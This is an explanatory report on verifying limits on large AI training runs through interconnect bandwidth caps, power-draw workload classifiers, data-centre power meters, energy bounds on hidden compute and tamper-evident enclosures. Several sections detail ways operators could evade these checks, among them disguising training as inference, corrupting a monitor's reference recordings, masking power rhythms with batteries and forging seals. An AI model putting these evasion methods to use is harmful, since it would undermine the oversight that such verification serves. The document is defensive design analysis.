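### Imposing a cap on installed accelerators

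The simplest method is to remove cables. In an NVL72 rack, an inspector could disconnect the scale-out NICs, leave NVLink connected and allow one slow connection for users' text. The storage cards would have to be disconnected too. Inspectors could count the cables during random visits, and cameras could watch the racks between visits. Seals on the unused ports would reveal a temporary reconnection.

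Older servers with eight H100s are harder to divide this way. A pod of 128 GPUs spans 16 of these servers, which need their NICs at full speed to communicate within the pod. The bandwidth limit therefore has to go on the cables leaving the pod's switch.

Data-centre switches can already limit the speed of individual ports, so an operator could set a cap without buying anything. But the operator also administers the switch and could remove the cap in seconds, so a verifier would need signed records of the settings from firmware it trusted, or its own measurements on the cable. Scher and Thiergart prefer special equipment with a physical toggle that allows either about 1 megabit a second or the usual 400 gigabits. An inspector or a camera can see the toggle's position. Ordinary Ethernet cables carry at least a gigabit a second, a thousand times the slow setting, so the verifier would also have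 to check that nobody had made the approved equipment faster than it appeared. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole approach as highly feasible within two years.

A replacement NIC or other interlock can limit bandwidth according to which device is receiving the data. It would share the encryption keys for full-speed traffic only within the declared pod, as in encrypted cluster formation, and limit all other traffic. An operator could then rearrange pods without moving cables, if the verifier approved the new list of devices. The verifier would check the NIC's attestation and its seal. Because the cap applies to the whole pod, dividing 1 megabit per second equally among 128 NICs would leave each with about 8 kilobits per second, so the pod would probably need a single exit for outside traffic.

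Signed firmware could impose the cap without new parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that connect only to a predefined list of approved chips and need explicit authorisation to join a larger network. As with offline licensing, the manufacturer would have to write the firmware and owners would have to install it. Attestation could confirm that a particular chip was running it.

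As with network taps, a hidden second link would defeat any of these methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that about 500 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for pods to train together. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. They acknowledge that a cap imposed through network equipment is easy to abandon. A state that openly leaves the treaty can reconnect its cables, so the cap verifies compliance but does little to enforce it.

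### How long a synchronisation takes

To synchronise a model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, every group of accelerators has to receive about two numbers per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes, from the others. This takes 32 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, and 3.6 hours over a 1-gigabit link. Synchronising at every step over the slower link would make training impractically slow.

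Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronising less often and by compressing what they send. The average communication time per step is then:

2 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (link speed × steps between synchronisations × compression factor)

| Link out of the pod | One full synchronisation | Average per step, synchronising every 100 steps with 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 32 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
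| 1 Gb/s | 3.6 hours | 1.3 seconds |
| 100 Mb/s | 36 hours | 13 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s | 148 days | 21 minutes |

Llama's training took about 6.2 seconds a step. With both savings, a 1-gigabit cap would lengthen each step by about a fifth, and the delay would disappear if the GPUs kept computing while the data moved. A 100-megabit cap would roughly double the time. The cap becomes a serious obstacle only at around 1 megabit.

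Scher and Thiergart used similar reasoning to reach a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. They assumed the same two savings and a central server that does the adding, which halves the data each pod receives. Under those assumptions, training would need about 13 megabytes a second. They wanted a cap that would slow training about 100-fold and still leave room for the 85 kilobytes a second of users' text.

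Meta's run spread each batch over about 128 pods, or 16,384 GPUs. A single pod would need about 13 minutes to process the same batch. At 1 megabit a second, communication alone would take 11 to 21 minutes per step, depending on how the pods added up their gradients, so all 16,384 GPUs would train the model little or no faster than one pod of about 128.

Pipeline parallelism needs less traffic than sharing uncompressed gradients. Each token's activations in Llama are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, some 15,000 times the size of the token itself. Scher and Thiergart considered a developer who designs a model to suit the cap, with only 5,000 numbers per token. At 1 megabit a second, the activations for 12.5 tokens could pass between pods each second. Compressing them 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. They caution that activations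 in sparser models might be compressed much further, and that larger models don't need proportionally more activations per token.

The cap also makes it impractical to load a model, since Llama's weights would take 75 days to enter a pod at 1 megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to later work. This is a weakness because a pod that can receive a full set of weights quickly might also be able to send one. A verifier could open the fast path only for incoming data. The pod could then load a model but would still have to send its own updates over the slow link.

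### Low-communication training

The savings in the calculation come from research on training across sites with slow connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a way to train large models on several poorly connected pools of accelerators. Each pool trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the pools combine their changes and start the next round from the result.

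In the original DiLoCo experiments, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well as one trained conventionally, although its pools synchronised only once every 500 steps. In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated the method with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than the baseline when the pools synchronised every 125 steps and worse still at every 500. Later that year, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The company reported a 400-fold reduction in communication, with the GPUs computing 83% of the time.

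Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google tested whether quality falls as models grow in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training at larger sizes, with well-tuned runs sometimes reaching a lower loss (prediction error). That matters for a bandwidth cap because it removes one reason to expect DiLoCo to fail for large models, though the largest model tested was only a fortieth of Llama's size.

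Compression has also improved. The 100-fold figure that Scher and Thiergart used came from CocktailSGD, a 2023 method that compressed gradients 117-fold without loss of quality, but only when fine-tuning a finished model. SparseLoCo, published in 2025, compresses updates when training from scratch. Its pools send only 1–3% of the entries in each update, at 2 bits each, and in tests on a 512-million-parameter model it outperformed uncompressed DiLoCo. If the position of each entry takes another 12 bits, the update is 40 to 110 times smaller than if every number were sent in 2 bytes. The savings from infrequent synchronisation and from compression can therefore be combined, at least in small models.

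Developers can also reduce the bandwidth they need by letting GPUs compute while they exchange data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues combined this with sending the model in parts and reducing the precision of the updates, and reported similar quality on billion-parameter models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *LACCO* (2026) also uses this overlap. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses hardware failures during such runs, and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) studies training across unequal hardware. A developer hiding a large run among scattered pods would face both problems.

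Training also does not always need a central server. In the gossip methods that *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) builds on, each worker exchanges updates only with its neighbours. The verifier would have to cap every pod's connections, since there may be no single hub.

Pipeline parallelism has made similar progress. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model over 500-megabit-per-second links in 2023. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reported training billion-parameter models over links as slow as 80 megabits per second, with no loss of quality, by compressing activations and their gradients up to 100-fold.

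Together these results rule out caps of hundreds of megabits a second and cast doubt on caps of tens. They don't yet show that anyone could train a model of Llama's size at 1 megabit a second, but a further 100-fold reduction in traffic would cut each step from 21 minutes to 13 seconds, and the cap would then only double the training time. The verifier can't simply lower the cap, because users' text, at 85 kilobytes a second, already uses about two-thirds of a 1-megabit cap. Compressing that text would allow a somewhat lower cap. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could take less than 1 bit each instead of 17, in which case a cap of about 40 kilobits a second might still allow normal service.

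Low-communication training also makes accelerators outside the monitored pods more useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so an agreement could not safely exempt them. Baker and colleagues treat ruling out large, decentralised collections of chips as a separate goal of verification.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

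A cap mainly slows work in which many pods update the same weights, but a growing share of the computing behind new models goes into other work, including inference for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. The attempts are generated by inference and leave the pod as ordinary text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025, with contributors around the world generating attempts.

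The pods that generate text occasionally need updated weights. At 1 megabit a second, sending all of Llama's weights takes 75 days, but sending an update compressed 100-fold takes about 18 hours. These pods would run a slightly outdated model, which may be acceptable in some forms of reinforcement learning. The 48-hour windows would allow a complete refresh.

Synthetic data needs even less traffic, because the generating model does not have to change. One pod training a model like Llama processes about 21,000 tokens a second, or 45 kilobytes a second of incoming data, about a third of the proposed cap. A pod writes about 8,000 tokens a second, so if a developer kept only one token in a hundred, it would take about 260 pods working full time to supply one training pod. The cap would not slow these 34,000 GPUs, which would look like a large text service.

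Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that interconnect limits would not prevent this. The weights would still change only as fast as one pod could update them, but that limit matters less as the generated data becomes more valuable. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include fixed sets in their plan for an international pause on large training runs, but expect distributed training and the splitting of tasks to weaken them quickly. A verifier could combine the cap with records of where each pod sends its text, since customers' answers and training data should go to different places, though an operator could still evade this check by posing as its own customer.

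### Costs for legitimate services

A text service would lose little if its pods were large enough and the cap suited its workload. But the proposed cap is only about 1.5 times the text traffic of one pod of H100s, and newer accelerators or better software could serve enough tokens to exceed it. The verifier would then have to compress the text, shrink the pods or raise the cap. Smaller pods could make each GPU less productive, because large models run more efficiently when many chips share the work.

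The cap would affect services that produce images or video much more. A 1-megabyte image would occupy a pod's entire outgoing link for eight seconds, and a single high-definition video stream at 5 megabits a second would need five times the cap. Uploads of long recordings or large files would cause similar delays on the incoming link. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Another option is a generous limit on incoming data and a strict one on outgoing data, so that a model could examine images but reply only in text.

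Operators would also lose flexibility within a data centre. Some services use one group of GPUs to read each prompt and another to write the answer, and pass large intermediate results between the two. Under a cap, both groups would have to fit inside one pod. Operators also could not temporarily move spare GPUs from one pod to another without changing equipment that inspectors had approved.

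## Inferring the workload from power draw

A bandwidth cap limits how many accelerators can train a model together, but it doesn't show what the chips inside a pod are computing. Power measurements might show this, because training and serving a model use a chip's circuits in different patterns, and the current flowing into the chip follows those patterns. A verifier can record the current with a clamp on a cable, without reading any data or opening the GPU.

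### What a probe on the power cable measures

In each training step, the forward pass runs a batch of text through the model, the backward pass calculates the gradients, and the optimiser update changes the weights. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of the HBM, so the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time and the current drops briefly. Serving a model needs only forward passes, so it doesn't cause this drop.

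For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp recorded these changes with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clamps round a cable. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the loop. A steady current produces no voltage, and their coil responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it shows the pattern of the current but not the total power. A training step may last a second, too slow for the coil to register directly, but the strength of the fast fluctuations changes from one phase of the step to the next. Software can follow the step by averaging that strength over each two-millisecond interval.

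The GPU also measures itself with built-in counters like those that Fleet Intelligence reads. But an operator who controls the server could forge the values, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Neither trick works on a probe that belongs to the verifier. To change what the probe records, the operator has to change how the GPU runs, which usually slows it down.

This advantage depends on keeping the operator away from the probe and its cable. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Developers might object to such measurements, because researchers have used power and magnetic signals from chips to recover a neural network's architecture and, in some cases, its weights.

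### Classifiers trained on labelled recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings on one H200. They covered 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI conditions such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. They recorded each pairing of model and task, and each non-AI condition, ten times. They calculated 30 features from each recording, mostly describing how the signal divides among frequencies. None of the features depends on the signal's overall strength.

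A random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote, first classified each recording as AI work or other computing, and then classified the AI work as training or inference. On models absent from its training data, it correctly classified 97% of recordings. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right for 55%. The probe took about 10 million samples a second, but accuracy fell only to about 95% at 38,000 samples a second. A verifier could therefore use cheaper equipment that exposes less of the developer's work.

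Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways: splitting up the optimiser update, slowing the GPU, mixing in decoy inference, and mixing decoy inference with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. When the forest was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the disguised training for every disguise except LoRA mixed with decoy inference, where it caught an estimated 48–88%. Adding a rule that searches for the brief drop in power from a single optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

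The conditions favoured the detector. Each recording contained one activity running in a loop, and every recording of training included at least one complete update. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing (prefill), not answer generation (decode). A real service does both, and a real operator can switch jobs at any moment.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the GPU's own counters instead. They read nine values once a second on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200, in 1,404 runs that took about 117 GPU-hours. Their random forest classified 30-second windows as training or other work with 98.2% accuracy. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. Accuracy was above 99% on each type of GPU absent from the model's training data.

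They then played attacker and defender for five rounds, using 20 kinds of disguise. In the last round, the attacker could examine the previous round's classifier and adapt to it, and some disguises escaped that classifier up to 94% of the time. The defender then retrained on these disguises, leaving out one at a time. The new classifier recognised every disguise it had trained on, but detected only 43–87% of the training hidden by the one left out. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. Training across several GPUs was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% in servers with up to eight GPUs, because communication between the chips left extra traces in the counters.

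Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have a physical advantage. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times the energy of running the model on it once. An operator can spread out that energy use or train less, but cannot avoid it. The two researchers state that their results hold only if the counters are trustworthy. A real system would need a protected path for reading the counters, signed readings, and attestation of the monitoring software. An external probe doesn't need the protected path, but it measures only one signal, while the counters provide nine.

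In both studies, classifiers were much weaker against the hardest disguises when they had no earlier examples of them, and an operator who wants to cheat will look for a disguise the verifier has not anticipated.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed an alternative that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the GPU while it runs each permitted job and later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this method on 23.4 hours of current measurements taken from one H200 with a Rogowski coil.

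1. The verifier records the declared work, which in this test was decode, prefill and sitting idle.
2. Software divides these recordings into five-second windows and builds an isolation forest from them. The forest splits the data at random until each window stands alone. An unusual window separates after only a few splits and receives a high score.
3. The verifier makes a second set of recordings of declared work and places the alarm threshold so that 5% of those windows score above it.
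4. During monitoring, the software scores a new, overlapping window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and stops after five in a row do not.

For the main test, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between periods of inference in one day's recordings. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that were recorded in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. In 47 cases an earlier alarm was still on when the burst began. Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor had flagged few of the training-free gaps in those recordings. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

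The check also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each of five groups of disguised training. The margin was small for the group in which training ran alongside inference on the same GPU. Its lowest-scoring window was 0.017 above the upper end of the estimated range for the threshold. For comparison, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled examples from the same GPU caught all 188 bursts too, but raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of decode. He also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published data. The one trained on disguised examples misclassified all of his declared prefill as training. The one trained without them wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prefill, but missed one of the three runs that hid training alongside inference. His versions scored lower than the originals on the original data,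 so the comparison is rough, but it still shows that a classifier can do poorly on a permitted job that its training data did not cover well.

An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. Hidden training, open training and scientific computing all received similar scores, and the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The check therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every job. Under an agreement that bans only training, the verifier would have to investigate many harmless jobs.

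### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on its reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways to see how the monitor would fail. A failure is loud if it produces alarms on permitted work, so the verifier learns that something is wrong, and silent if the monitor misses hidden training without raising any such alarms.

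An incomplete set of reference recordings can cause frequent false alarms. When Kimpson built the forest and set the threshold using only decode recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. Inspectors could not use such a monitor, but they would know that the recordings were incomplete.

The same gap triggers no alarms if the missing job appears in the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson again built the forest from decode alone, but set the threshold with both decode and idle recordings. The idle windows scored very high because the forest had no examples of them, and they raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Training, which scores about 0.7 in the complete check, also fell below this threshold. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on decode or on an idle GPU. This could happen without any cheating if inspectors forgot to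 record one of the declared jobs for the forest.

An operator could also corrupt the reference by secretly training while the inspectors record. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so it rises to the level of the training scores once training makes up about 5% of the windows. Adding 18 training windows to 340 honest ones hid the hardest of the runs that combined training with inference. Corrupting the recordings used to build the forest required a slightly larger share of training. At 7%, the monitor no longer flagged any windows from a full fine-tuning run.

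A verifier can test for silent failure with a positive control, a job the verifier knows is training and expects the monitor to flag. The monitor with the idle recordings in the wrong place flagged only 0.17% of open training, so one such test would have exposed the failure. But the monitor corrupted by 18 windows still flagged more than 99% of open training, so only a control that closely resembled permitted work would have revealed the problem.

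Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator cannot train during them. They should also record over several days, because in a smaller experiment, references taken from four minutes of a single decode run flagged an average of 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Nuclear inspectors similarly have to establish that a template is authentic before they compare a warhead with it.

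### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a verifier monitoring 100,000 GPUs independently would get about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or more than 270,000 a day. To reduce this to one a day across the cluster, each GPU would have to average about 274 years between false alarms.

The rate itself is uncertain because it rests on a single event. The 8.8 hours comprised 8.35 hours on an idle GPU, which produced the alarm, and only 0.475 hours of decode, which produced none. Kimpson calculated 95% upper bounds for both conditions:

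| Condition | Observed false alarms | Upper bound per GPU | Upper bound for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 in 8.35 hours | 0.6 an hour | 60,000 an hour |
| Decode | 0 in 0.475 hours | 6.3 an hour | 630,000 an hour |

Narrowing these bounds would require much longer tests. To show with 95% confidence that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs raises less than one false alarm a day, the verifier would need to run the whole cluster for about three days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, without a false alarm. False alarms are a bigger problem for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. If its 3.1% false-positive rate applied to each 30-second window, 100,000 GPUs that never trained would produce about 370,000 false flags an hour.

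A verifier can combine alarms from several GPUs, because training a large model uses many at once. Suppose that false alarms last ten seconds each and occur independently, and that the 100,000 GPUs sit in 12,500 servers of eight. Across the cluster, false alarms from two GPUs in the same server would then overlap about 25 times an hour, and from three only about once every 42 hours. Requiring three overlapping alarms in one server would remove nearly all false alarms and still catch a job that used all eight GPUs.

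Real false alarms may not be independent, though. A software update or a new type of customer request could change the current drawn by every GPU in the cluster at once. The signature also drifted between Kimpson's recordings. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day used to set the threshold but 0.1% on the previous day. Kimpson didn't test any rule that combined several GPUs.

A verifier could also use the alarms only to choose which declared jobs to rerun. The monitor would then not need to be accurate enough to justify an accusation, but hidden jobs would have to trigger alarms more often than honest ones for the method to be better than choosing at random.

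### From one GPU to a working cluster

Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many. Kimpson's model fitted on one GPU, so the recordings contain no pauses for communication with other accelerators. Such pauses might make training easier to recognise, but large-scale serving also spreads a model over many chips and would have pauses too.

Nobody has tested one probe on several GPUs either. The H200 in these experiments is a plug-in card with its own power cable, and even there the probe missed the current the card drew through its PCIe slot. In an NVL72 rack, a probe outside the tray would record the combined current of four GPUs, two CPUs and the rest of the tray, which could hide one GPU's optimiser update. Measuring each GPU separately would probably require sensors inside the tray.

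Kimpson did not test disguises that were adapted to the detector. An operator with a similar probe could keep changing a hidden job until its current resembled that of permitted work, much as the attackers in Rahman and Tajdari's last round adjusted their jobs to the classifier. Kimpson also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best in the other two studies. It is unknown how well the method would work for a provider that serves dozens of models to varying numbers of users. Every type of permitted work needs its own recordings, and each addition widens the range of acceptable signals.

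### One meter for a whole data centre

A single meter on a building's power supply would keep false alarms from multiplying. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they all compute and then all pause to exchange gradients, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one in which training steps repeated 0.5 to 1.5 times a second.

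The rhythm varies because one slow GPU delays all the others, and overheating or congested network links can lengthen steps for hours. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency fails when the step time drifts. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the strongest path through the frames, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. A slowly changing rhythm produces a strong path, while the irregular power draw of inference does not.

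With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of windows, the method caught at least 96% of five-minute windows in which the operator trained openly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over one second, which cancels out much of a one-second rhythm, detection fell to 32%.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight kinds of disguise, including changes to the timing of steps, the shape of the power curve and the mix of jobs. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method for long. The strongest version hid 73% of five-minute windows and did not slow the GPU. But training a 30-million-parameter model to the same loss took 93% more computing with that version, and 267% more with another.

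To catch more of these runs, the verifier can combine evidence from successive windows and raise an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for an honest data centre. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 0.1% per site, the combined test caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the verifier watched, because their windows looked no more suspicious than honest ones. If the simulation is accurate, a verifier watching 100 data centres would have at most a 10% chance of raising any false alarm, compared with thousands of false alarms an hour from separate GPU monitors in a single cluster.

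The simulation may not be accurate enough for such a low rate. Its model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference power. Loads other than ordinary training can also have a regular rhythm. The researchers simulated five of these, including inference requests that arrived in regular surges and the oscillation of a GPU's power controls. Every detector they tried classified these loads as training in at least 97% of cases. A permitted fine-tuning job would also trigger the alarm.

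Steps can also be too slow for the method, which searches for rhythms that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. Meta's steps for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds each, so they repeated 0.16 times a second. The verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would need longer frames to measure them. An operator could also install batteries that charge during the pauses and discharge during computation, so that the meter records a nearly constant load. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to place the meter between the batteries and the accelerators.

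Finding secret data centres by their electricity use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, but a load of that size could also come from something other than AI. An operator could also generate its own electricity, so the local utility would never record the load.

### How much hidden computing an energy meter can miss

A rhythm in the power draw may reveal training, but it does not measure how much computing the chips did. Total energy seems a better guide to the amount, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work an operator could do on a GPU without using more energy than the declared work could explain.

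The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, on the data, on the chip's voltage and on how far the data has to travel. The verifier has to allow for the most energy that the declared work could have used. If the operator does that work more cheaply, the difference is available for hidden operations:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

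The overhead is the power the chip draws for anything other than computing. Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead and the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 GPUs. An operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the overhead varied by 41 watts. Among hidden operations, those on 8-bit numbers used the least energy, about 0.51 picojoules each.

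An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of this, or 131 trillion, the range of 1.09 picojoules per operation leaves 143 watts unexplained, and the overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, those 184 watts could power about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit speed. The hidden work can exceed that peak because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast. It also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. At 42% utilisation it just fits, which makes this the worst case for the verifier.

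The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because it assumes that the operator can reach the most favourable value of every term at once. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on an A100 that used almost the same energy. One job did only the declared work, while the other did the same number of declared operations with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden ones. The second job passed the energy test while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For an A100, the amount of hidden work that a power meter alone cannot rule out is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of the chip's capacity, even when the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work.

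Further information lowers the upper bound, with each row in the table adding to the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden workload, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model computations measured in the study | 0.071 |
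| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was never as low as that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row is the hardest to achieve. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, so the verifier has to know the clock speed during the original job. A power meter does not measure clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use against an operator who might cheat. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work lowers the bound only to about 1. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's radio emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

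The third row applies only if the operator wants useful results from the hidden computation. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. The two language-model computations used about five times as much energy per operation. Other useful work might use less, and the study measured only one model, so 0.059 is not a general limit.

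The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter. A separate meter on the supply would add its own errors and include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the range. The study does not extend the formula to many GPUs, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work. Even if the lowest figure applied to every chip, 100,000 A100s could hide the work of 5,900 running at full speed, enough for 10^25 operations in about two months.

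## How tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures work

Power probes, interlocks and co-processors are of little use if the operator can open the case and rewire them. Tamper-evident enclosures show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later, while tamper-responsive enclosures act as soon as they detect it. A newer type derives its secret key from the physical properties of its walls, so damage to a wall changes the key.

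### Seals, surface patterns and inspections

An inspector can close a server tray, fix a numbered seal across the joint and record the number. On the next visit, the inspector checks that the seal is intact and the number matches. An attacker may try to lift the seal without damaging it or replace it with a copy. Better seals have a random feature that even their maker cannot reproduce. For example, the inspector could cover the screws with clear lacquer containing glitter, photograph the pattern and later compare it with a new photograph. Hard resin poured over a circuit board also shows damage. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for hardware security modules (devices that store cryptographic keys), describes an epoxy coating that resists an attack and leaves evidence of it.

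Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build than tamper-responsive ones, because seals need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

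Random inspections can reveal tampering even if inspectors miss most forged seals. Suppose an operator has opened 1% of the 25,000 trays in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs and forged their seals, and inspectors recognise only one forgery in five. Each random inspection then has a 0.2% chance of exposing the operator, and about 1,500 inspections, or 6% of the trays, give a 95% chance of at least one discovery. But this assumes that the chance of spotting each forgery is independent of the others. If the operator has perfected a way to copy the seal, inspectors may miss every copy, however many trays they examine.

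Cameras cover the time between visits, but an operator might tamper with the video. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as more effective than remote video, partly because someone could fake a feed with AI. Visits can be staged too. In the Super Micro smuggling case, one defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking everyone's credentials against a list submitted beforehand, testing whether the equipment works and checking labels for tampering. They also propose requiring customers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A verifier could also recall randomly chosen sealed devices and take them apart in a laboratory, which would reveal forgeries that an inspector with a torch would miss.

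### Meshes, sensors and batteries

Most tamper-responsive enclosures contain a mesh, a thin conducting track that winds back and forth through the wall so closely that a drill would cut or touch it. The protection works as follows:

1. A circuit inside the enclosure repeatedly measures the mesh's electrical properties.
2. It compares them with a reference recorded when the enclosure was new.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the circuit raises an alarm.
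4. The device erases its keys or takes some stronger action before the attacker reaches the parts inside.

A cut track raises the mesh's resistance, and a short circuit between two tracks lowers it. Other designs measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to store charge between them. Capacitance can also change when an object comes close or the material between the tracks is disturbed.

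An attacker might try to disable the monitoring circuit instead of attacking the wall. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest extra sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Temperature matters because chilled memory keeps its contents longer after the power goes off, which could give an attacker time to read a key. They also suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response by itself, so that disabling one part would not stop the response.

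All of this has to work while the device is unplugged, in storage or in transit, which normally requires a battery. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues argue that a device must treat even a brief loss of power as tampering, because an attacker could have altered the monitoring system in the meantime. The device would therefore respond to a flat battery as if it were an attack.

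Meshes are also difficult to make and to use on large equipment. IBM's security modules require many intricate manufacturing steps and intensive quality control. Nobody can open a mesh and seal it again. Staat and colleagues say that ageing and environmental changes make reliable detection harder across a whole server than around a small card.

### Detecting a needle by radio

To protect a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh, Staat and colleagues put a transmitting and a receiving antenna inside its metal case. The received signal combines many reflections from the walls, boards and cables, and a needle pushed through the lid alters some of them. How the objects in the case affect the signal is too complex to calculate in practice, so an attacker could not easily add something that cancels the needle's effect.

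Their monitor measures the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. At each one it compares the current strength, a, with the reference strength, b:

difference = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)

The score is 0 if the strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A signal twice as strong as its reference scores 0.2. The monitor averages the scores over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

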